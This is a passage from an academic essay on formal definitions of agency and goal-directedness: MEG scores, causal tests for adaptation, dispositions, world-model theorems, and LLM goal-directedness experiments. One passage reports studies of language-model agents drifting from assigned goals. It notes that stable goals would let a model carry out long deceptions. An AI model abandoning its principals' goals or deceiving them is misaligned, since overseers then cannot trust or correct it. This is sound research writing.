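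MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change when a constant is added to the utility or when the utility is multiplied by any number except zero. This holds because $\beta$ is fitted. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, the model would predict that a perfect mouse finds the cheese 88 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent if all the utilities were doubled, although doubling them doesn't change what the mouse wants. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because a longer series of choices gives more evidence.

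They also prove that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variables, its MEG score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for distant results. But this also means that MEG can't distinguish the mouse's wish for cheese from a wish to be in a particular square. The test for terminal edges distinguishes them by disconnecting the cheese from the mouse's position.

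Their experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row, a goal in the top right corner, and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards the cliff. Measured against the environment's own reward, the best policy scored 37.8. In the second experiment, they enlarged the goal region, and this score fell to 16.8 with three goal squares and was 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. When the measure was not restricted to that reward and could use any utility, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares explained it well.

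In the other experiment, they made the policy choose random actions some of the time:

| Share of random actions | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

People who choose badly would score low on the measure in the first column, which uses the true reward. Taking one action in ten at random cuts that score from 37.8 to 2.4, probably because an agent trying to avoid the cliff should almost never step off it by accident. The score drops less with a more flexible utility, but then the system's apparent goal is no longer the one it was built to pursue. The scores in the second column are also only lower bounds, because the search may miss the best utility.

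In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues compare MEG, their measure, with Kenton and colleagues' 2022 definition. They complain that nobody has said what makes a variable a mechanism. They also point out that MEG gives a degree, while the older test gives a yes or no, and that they have actually run MEG. They treat a utility as a hypothesis about the system's mind that the observer adds to the model, whereas Kenton and colleagues look for it among the variables already there. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG's main drawback is that its results may not hold outside the conditions in which they measured the behaviour.

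That drawback is serious for judging adaptation, because scoring each environment separately can't detect that the frozen two-entry table has failed to adapt. Before the swap, the table always pulls the better arm, so it scores the maximum, 0.69, for collecting coins. After the swap, it always pulls the worse arm but still scores 0.69, because $\beta$ is now allowed to be negative.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to altered environments, and leave the details to later work. One way to do this is to require the same utility and the same $\beta$ in every environment. With two environments, the prediction must then give pulling right after the swap the same probability it gave pulling left before the swap. The best prediction for the frozen table therefore gives left and right equal probability. The next table gives average scores per decision, assuming that the Q-learner has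 settled and has stopped making random pulls.

| | Each environment alone | One utility and one $\beta$ for both |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen table, arms swapped | 0.69 | 0 |
| Q-learner, arms swapped | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Erratic device, $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.7$ | 0.69 | 0.05 |

This joint score combines the refinement with MEG and gets all three cases right without a bound. It also closes the loophole in the regret test, since a utility that is indifferent between everything a system does predicts no better than chance. But it is stricter towards people. Someone who makes both of Allais's choices scores 0 on that pair, despite passing the regret test perfectly. The joint score also doesn't exclude the history table or the one-bit controller, which score well because they behave well.

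### Agents and devices

MEG has a close relative in the earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and others. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of error. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

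$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the possible agents give to the behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for devices.

In the test world, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device determines each move from what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. With six possible things in front and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices, but only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

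Suppose the triangle goes straight to the red balloon in ten moves, each the only best move. The paper's formulas give this behaviour a probability of at least 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/880 if it is a device, so the probability that it is an agent is at least 95 per cent. If it then continues in the same direction for another ten squares, with no other balloon that way, the device explanation becomes many millions of times more probable than the agent explanation. A straight walk is enough for something to count as an agent in this world because the observer considers so few goals.

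The thermostat is near the borderline, since "heat when it is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues say that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo lends itself strongly to description as an agent, because its goal takes a few words to state while its weights look like a long list of arbitrary numbers. They say this even of the network without any search through future moves, when it only reacts to the position on the board, so they disagree with Kenton and colleagues about frozen policies. Someone who finds it odd to deny agency to a trained Go program will prefer Orseau and colleagues' verdict, but their method gives no way to examine what the program would do if the rules changed.

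The triviality problem also arises here. If descriptions may use unlimited computation, a device can contain a complete planner and a goal, so the evidence for agency can never exceed the length of the planner's description. If descriptions are penalised for the computation they use but agents' planning is exempt, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily.

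Their treatment of changing goals is less strict than the fixed-utility refinement. At step $t$ they allow a probability of $1/(t+1)$ that the agent switches to another goal. If the three other balloons share this probability equally, a switch at step 50 makes the behaviour 150 times less likely than keeping the same goal would. Four moves that are nearly certain under the new goal make up for that, since random guessing among four directions would get all four right with probability 1/256. A system that changes its goal at every step gains nothing from this allowance. On this account, someone who gives up chess after twenty years or loses her faith remains an agent, without needing a utility elaborate enough to cover her whole life.

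### Goal-directedness in language models

Because of the triviality problem, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in using these measures to score a large language model on the text it writes. Researchers have instead given models tasks whose results can be judged good or bad by an outside standard.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take up the problem of separating skill from motivation. They compare a model's result $R_\pi$ with the best result open to something with the same capabilities:

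$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

The set $\Pi_c$ contains the policies with capability level $c$. A score of 1 means that the model uses its full capability, even if it does the task badly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower it could build if it always measured that carefully. All eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger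 task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it did not take any more.

No model was fully goal-directed in this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The tests measure only whether a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and a model trained to keep its answers short may have been pursuing brevity instead.

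Dividing by capability would solve the problem of the chess beginner, who may be using all the skill he has. But it can't serve as a general definition of agency unless someone measures capability separately. If the frozen table's only capability is pulling left, it uses that capability fully and scores 1 whenever the left arm is better.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether one goal explains a model's behaviour across many situations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. One would expect this from a model trying to reach the goal wherever it is.

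The model departed slightly from this pattern when the grid contained a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The model nearly always reached the goal in the grid without a door, so its regret there was small, and a loose bound on regret would not detect the key's effect. But its mistakes weren't random, and a second, weaker goal would predict them better than a general tendency to err. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learnt from games that keys mean progress.

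They also trained small classifiers to decode the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of its mistaken moves would have been correct if the decoded grid had been accurate, so some moves that seem to show a lack of motivation may instead result from false beliefs about the grid. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded one. Neither this experiment nor the block-stacking one tests the adaptation criterion itself, because neither compared a model's policy before and after a change in what its actions do, such as making "up" move it down.

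Longer tasks give more direct evidence about whether the goal stays fixed. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, found that all the agents it tested tended to drift further from their assigned goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to do something else, apparently in part because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in their own records. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models, told to maximise profit for an imaginary hedge fund, mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course.

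Such a model responds to its circumstances, but no fixed utility over profits explains its behavior. Under the refinement, it is less clearly an agent than a model that ignores the inherited record. That ranking is useful for safety because a model that can't hold a goal for long is also poor at carrying out a long deception. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that agents that resist drift would lose that limitation.

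## Requiring the system's own adaptation, an inner model, or only a degree of agency

Even with one fixed utility, the definition can attribute a person's adaptation to an object the person chose. Suppose a plumber chooses a rock to block a pipe. Let $S$ be the rock's size and $F$ the flow. If the experimenter widens the pipe before the plumber chooses, the plumber picks a bigger rock, so $\tilde S$ responds to $\tilde F$. If a pump sets the flow regardless of the rock's size, the plumber has no reason to prefer any rock and takes the usual one. Both conditions for a terminal edge hold, and a single goal, reducing the flow, explains all the plumber's choices. The algorithm therefore labels the rock's size a decision.

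Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat adapts only when considered together with its creation process, meaning the design, training or selection that produced it, and they would say the same of the rock. They admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. Including the creation process helps with prediction, because someone who knows what the plumber wanted will expect the rock to fit. But a doorstop and its carpenter meet the definition for the same reason, as does almost anything that someone designed with care. A natural fix is to require the system to adapt by itself.

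### Proper agents

Tom Everitt suggested something like this in the online discussion where he traced the spinal reflex to evolution. He called systems "proper agents" if they are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. He thought a human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that an ant deciding to fight probably wouldn't quite. He described his thoughts as half-developed and gave no formal condition.

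One possible condition fixes when the creation process ends and allows only later mechanism interventions. The rock, the ordinary thermostat and the frozen two-entry table then fail. People pass even though evolution and upbringing produced them, because the condition depends only on whether the creation process would have to run again. But the one-bit controller and the history table also pass, so the repair does not remove the clearest false positives.

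The moth population also meets the condition, since nobody has to remake it when the survival rates change. This is a problem for Everitt's account of the reflex. If the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, evolution must have had agency, and that agency can't be attributed to a designer because evolution has none. The condition also requires the creation process to end at a definite point, which it doesn't for some systems. A child's upbringing, for example, produces an agent, but much of it consists of learning that the child is already doing.

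### Finks, masks and mimics

An outsider can also supply the adaptation after the creation process has ended. Philosophers know this problem from dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that concern what a thing would do. The obvious analysis says that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. That analysis has well-known counterexamples, and "would adapt" has the same form.

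C. B. Martin described the first kind in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), arguing against the definition of a live wire as one that would pass current to a conductor that touched it. He imagined a dead wire attached to a device, an "electro-fink", that makes the wire live the moment a conductor touches it. The wire would pass current if touched, even though it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead on contact, so that no current would flow even though the wire is live until it is touched.

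An ordinary thermostat with a good service contract works like the electro-fink. If anyone rewires the heater to cool the room, an engineer arrives within minutes and installs the opposite rule. If the unit has no effect on the room, she leaves the factory rule in place. In a model that contains only the temperatures and the switch, the thermostat passes both conditions for a terminal edge, even though its designers are no longer involved. A reverse fink gives a false negative. Suppose a company suspends its program's learning whenever the incoming data look unusual. Every change in the effects of the program's actions then stops the learning that would have responded to it.

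David Lewis replied to Martin in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). He argued that a fragile glass has some intrinsic property, such as the way its molecules bond, that would join with a blow to break the glass if the glass kept the property for long enough after being struck. If the dead wire keeps its present structure while a conductor touches it, no current flows. If the thermostat keeps its present circuits while someone rewires the heater, it keeps its old rule, so it has no disposition to adapt. The suspended program does have that disposition, because its learning routine and the new data would together produce a new policy if the company left the routine running.

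So "would adapt" should mean that something inside the system would produce the new policy. In the Q-learner this is the updating rule, and in the one-bit controller it is the start-up routine. The frozen two-entry table contains nothing that would produce a new policy. Neither does the plumber's rock, since its new policy would come from the plumber.

Mark Johnston raised a different problem, masks, in 1992. A fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone dropped the box, though the packing doesn't change the glass. Lewis's condition handles this case poorly, because the glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. The formal test handles masks better. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner whose choices a human may override before they take effect, using separate variables for the choice and the action that follows. If the human overrides everything, the learner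 has no reason to respond to anything. But the algorithm requires a response in only one setting of the other mechanisms, and the learner responds in the settings where the human lets its choices through. If a model includes the mask, the test can therefore consider settings where the mask is removed.

The last kind is the mimic. In Lewis's example, a polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates polystyrene hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The corresponding false positive is a toy mouse that a hidden person steers by radio towards the cheese. Requiring an inner basis doesn't clearly exclude the toy, since its receiver and motor help cause each new move. Lewis said that fragile things break by a direct and standard process, which the dish doesn't undergo. A defender can say that adaptation has a standard process too. If that process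 consists of comparing how well different actions have worked, the Q-learner goes through it, while the toy and the history table don't. This would finally separate the Q-learner from the history table, but only by looking inside them, which the adaptation criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

The requirement also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The plumber's knowledge is intrinsic to the pair of plumber and rock, so excluding the pair requires saying that the agent is the smallest part that contains the basis for the adaptation. This correctly identifies the plumber as the agent. But in a firm where one manager sets every price, the agent would be the manager and not the firm. List and Pettit's firm with three directors would still be an agent, because no single director contains the procedure that combines their votes.

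Sometimes the basis for adapting is partly outside the body. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined in 1998 a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. If a shop moves, Otto changes his route because his notebook gives the new address. Without the notebook he wouldn't adapt, so either it is part of him or his adaptation isn't his own. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, such as a key's power to open a door, which it loses when someone changes the lock. If adaptability can be extrinsic too, requiring an intrinsic basis wrongly excludes people who adapt with help.

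### Representing what actions do

A more direct way to exclude lookup tables is to require the system to have some model of what its actions do. Miehling and colleagues build this into a definition of "functional agency", which a system has if it can do three things:

1. generate actions towards some objective, using information from its environment;
2. represent relationships between actions and outcomes;
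3. adapt its behaviour when that outcome model changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

The third condition refers to changes in the system's model, not in the world. The rain dancer meets it because he would stop if he came to believe that dancing drove the rain away. His false belief is part of what makes him an agent under this definition, and no separate clause about awareness is necessary.

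Miehling and colleagues grade each ability. An outcome model may contain only correlations ("association"), the effects of acting ("intervention"), or what would have happened if the system had acted otherwise ("counterfactual"). A system may adapt by using the context alone, changing its policy's parameters, or reflecting on its whole strategy. The last row of this table applies their terms to a case they don't discuss.

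| | How it generates actions | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | reactively | none | none |
| Language model | from a stored state | association | contextual |
| Robotic gripper | from a stored state | intervention | parametric |
| Human | from flexible knowledge | counterfactual | reflective |
| One-bit controller | reactively, by a stored rule | intervention | parametric |

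The controller's bit records whether switching on the unit warms or cools the room, and the controller determined its value by trying both settings of the switch. On a literal reading, the bit is a tiny model of an intervention. The controller therefore meets all three conditions and ranks above a language model in two of the three columns. Anyone who objects that a single bit isn't really a model has to say how many bits would be enough.

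The history table is harder to classify. Nothing in its file stands for how well an arm pays, although after eight pulls its place in the file does carry that information. Whether this counts as representing an outcome depends on what representing is. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give an exact answer for simple machines. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only clues about the hidden state of the world. Biehl and Virgo take a machine that has internal states, receives inputs and produces an output in each state. An interpretation $\psi$ assigns to each internal state $m$ a set of beliefs about the hidden state, in the form of probabilities. It must satisfy two conditions. When an input arrives, the beliefs of the machine's next state must be the ones that Bayes' rule would give, and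 the machine's output $\omega(m)$ must be the best action for those beliefs:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

One of their machines stores a single number, which they interpret as the probability it assigns to the first of two hidden states. If the number is 0 and a certain input arrives, the machine's formula changes it to 0.25. In the matching decision problem, the hidden state had an even chance of changing from the second to the first. The input has probability 0.2 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, so Bayes' rule also gives $0.1/(0.1+0.3) = 0.25$.

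Biehl and Virgo require these beliefs to be consistent, but not to match the machine's real surroundings. They also ignore how the machine came about, which they mention as a difference from Kenton and colleagues. The two definitions disagree about whether an ordinary thermostat is an agent. One can interpret its states as beliefs that the room is cold or warm, and its output as the best action for something certain that the unit heats. If someone rewires the unit so that it no longer heats, the thermostat's beliefs are wrong but still consistent, so it remains an agent under Biehl and Virgo's definition.

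Biehl and Virgo's definition admits far more than thermostats. For any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and its input, we can construct a world with the same states, where inputs arrive at random and each one changes the world's state exactly as it changes the machine's. We can then interpret each internal state as certainty that the world is in the matching state, and set the reward to 1 for whatever the machine does there and 0 for anything else. The beliefs then follow Bayes' rule and every output is optimal. This construction isn't in the paper, but it seems to meet every condition, and it covers any deterministic lookup table. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition only as an example of the kind of answer they are looking for, and they call the machine *together with* a decision problem an agent. The definition would exclude some of these machines only if it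 restricted which decision problems count, for instance to simple ones about things outside the machine.

### When good performance implies a model

Other researchers have tried to prove that anything that performs well enough must have a model of its actual surroundings. An early attempt in cybernetics was Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, published as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the theorem shows much less than its title claims. It shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial.

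Their own theorem concerns an agent that keeps its regret low after many different changes to its environment. A small example shows the idea. A woman decides each day whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs her 1 and getting soaked costs her 4, so she should carry it when the chance of rain is above one quarter. An experimenter who can control the weather makes it rain for certain with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The woman knows $\lambda$. If the natural chance of rain is $r$, she switches to carrying the umbrella when

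$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,r = \tfrac14.$$

If she switches at $\lambda = 1/6$, solving the equation gives $r = 0.1$, so the experimenter has learned the natural chance of rain from her choices alone.

Richens and Everitt show that this works for whole networks of causes. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of a large class of interventions, its policies determine both the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility, including variables it can't observe. If its regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. For example, if a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment and still makes good decisions from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse,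 that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must know which change has occurred and do well under changes to every variable in its environment. Its best decision must depend on that environment, and the result holds for "almost all" decision problems, which excludes some finely balanced ones. Its decision also must not affect any part of the environment that in turn affects its utility. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but the mouse's move on the ice doesn't, because it changes the mouse's position. Richens and Everitt expect they can drop this assumption, which they say mainly simplifies the proofs.

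Richens and colleagues (2025) cover agents that act on their environment step by step. They relate their result to planning, which produces a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible and reachable from one another, and an agent that accepts a goal as an input and doesn't act at random. If the agent can handle goals of depth $n$, the error in the recovered model shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and also proves that less general agents contain enough information for a model.

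Neither theorem applies to the one-bit controller, because it performs well only under a few changes to its heater and pursues one temperature rather than long sequences of goals. In the environments where it performs well, the unit either heats or cools, and one bit is a complete model of which it does.

The history table does well at any payout rates. An observer could use it to measure the right arm's rate by adjusting the left arm's rate until the tenth pull went to each arm equally often. But this information comes from the first eight pulls. Before the first pull, the table's file contains nothing about these arms, so the observer would be recovering a model from the file and the pulls together.

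The theorems couldn't exclude lookup tables in any case. Suppose someone lists the woman's choices for $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The list changes from "leave it" to "carry it" between 0.16 and 0.17, which puts the natural chance of rain between about 0.096 and 0.107. The list contains this much of a world model in the theorem's sense, because an observer can work it out from the policy, but nothing in the list uses it to predict rain. Richens and Everitt intend the result to hold whatever an agent's architecture, so it doesn't distinguish a planner from a list of a planner's decisions.

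Requiring a world model therefore adds little to the fixed-utility refinement if having one only means that an observer could recover it. Low regret already implies such a model, though only a poor one if the class of environments is poor. A stronger requirement, that the system consult its model when it chooses, would exclude the lists. But it would need a definition of consulting a model, and researchers don't even agree on what a model is. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they use "world model" for things as different as video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions jointly. The requirement would also create false negatives, since a strictly myopic agent can be optimal at everything it cares about and still have no model worth recovering.

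### Degrees of adaptation

It may be a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues say that agency comes in degrees, along several dimensions that need not increase together. Four of them concern adaptation. Speed is how quickly a system adapts, and effectiveness is how well it performs afterwards. Robustness depends on which changes to the environment it can handle, and retargetability on which changes of goal. Here is how some of the earlier cases compare on these measures.

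| | Speed | Effectiveness | Changes it handles | Goals it can take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit controller | one morning | almost complete | a reversed heater | one temperature |
| History table | eight pulls | better arm 93% of the time | any steady payout rates | coins |
| Moth population | 37 generations to go from 10% to 99% dark | almost complete | any steady survival rates | survival |
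| Person | seconds to years | varies | very many | very many |

How effectively a system seems to adapt depends on how its performance is measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest comparing a system's performance with and without the intervention, and mention regret as a common measure. A device that pulls the two arms at random earns 0.55 coins a pull both before and after the swap, so it would look perfectly adaptable if one compared only its earnings. Its regret of 0.25 coins a pull shows that it performed poorly all along.

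The table helps to explain why few people want to call the controller an agent. The controller adapts quickly and effectively, but it handles almost nothing except a reversed heater. Many useful words apply by degrees, such as "tall", which has no sharp boundary even though people agree about most cases. On this view, the controller has some agency, much as a child of average height has some height, and nobody needs to find a missing property that would make it an agent.

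Treating agency as a matter of degree helps less with other cases. In principle, a version of Block's machine that listed everything a particular person would do in every situation would match her on all four measures. There is also no set way to weigh the dimensions against each other. MacDermott and colleagues judge that a human is more agentic than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat, but that the Go program AlphaGo is more coherent than a human and has far fewer options. They leave open whether a single measure could combine such differences.

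The absolutist who values honest choice for its own sake shows why it matters how these qualities combine. She has many options, a lot of influence and a very coherent policy, but in the model of her honesty she doesn't adapt at all. If her other qualities can make up for this, adaptation isn't necessary for agency, and the 2022 definition captured only one component of agency. If they can't, she is still a false negative.

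### Relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further and argues that a system's agency can't be meaningfully measured, even in degrees, without a reference frame. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. The paper argues that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on the choice of reference frame.

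A system's boundary can be drawn in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person with a stick, which one can treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings. One can also draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice may change quantities such as the optimal policy. For the source of action, the paper relies on Kenton and colleagues, whose verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Goals are relative because any behaviour fits some goal. For example, a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Adaptation is relative because a rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but fixed if only a change of rule counts. The same problem arose with the history table and the Q-learner.

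The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves an exact definition of frames and a proof to later work. Some steps of the argument are also weaker than others. The rock weighs less than the rock and the plumber together, but this doesn't make weight relative, because these are two different objects. Much of the relativity about boundaries likewise comes only from comparing different objects. The paper addresses this objection by arguing that its case also rests on the other three conditions.

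The case of the thermometer and its blueprint has a similar explanation. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the workshop's way of turning blueprints into thermometers. When people adopt a new temperature scale, the blueprint changes but this mechanism doesn't. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is which thermometers the workshop tends to produce, and this does change with the scale. As Kenton and colleagues remark, the two models don't contradict each other, because the same symbol refers to different things in them. Similarly, if the modeller of the thermostat with a service contract adds a variable for the rule that the engineer installs, that variable becomes the decision and the thermostat only carries it out.

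In physics, a passenger's speed relative to the track can be worked out from their speed relative to the train and the train's speed relative to the track. Frames for agency can be converted only from more detail to less. Someone with the detailed model of the thermometer can work out what a model without the blueprint would show, but someone with only the coarser model can't recover the detailed one. Kenton and colleagues leave a general treatment of omitting variables to future work. Everitt has said he expects that losing detail won't change whether a model contains any agents, though it may change their number and labels. The history table is evidence against this if a longer round counts as a loss of detail, because the table has an adapting policy when a round is one pull but not when it is ten.

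Frame-dependence answers some counterexamples, such as the thermostat that is an agent only when its designers are counted as part of the system. But the stronger counterexamples keep the frame fixed. The repaired one-bit controller meets the criterion with its variables, boundary and memory all settled in advance, and the objection is that it doesn't seem to be an agent in that frame. Moving to a different frame doesn't answer this objection. If any frame would do, the definition would also exclude nothing, since even the rock adapts in the frame that includes the plumber.

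A defender can avoid this by choosing the frame before running the test, based on what somebody needs to know. Suppose a company releases a program with a frozen policy and retrains it every month on its latest results. An analyst who wants to know how the program will respond to a change tomorrow should draw the boundary around the program alone, and will find that it doesn't adapt. An analyst who wants to know what it will be doing in a year should include the retraining, and will find that the larger system does adapt. Both get a definite answer, but each answer applies to a particular boundary and period, and the one-sentence definition from 2022 mentions neither.
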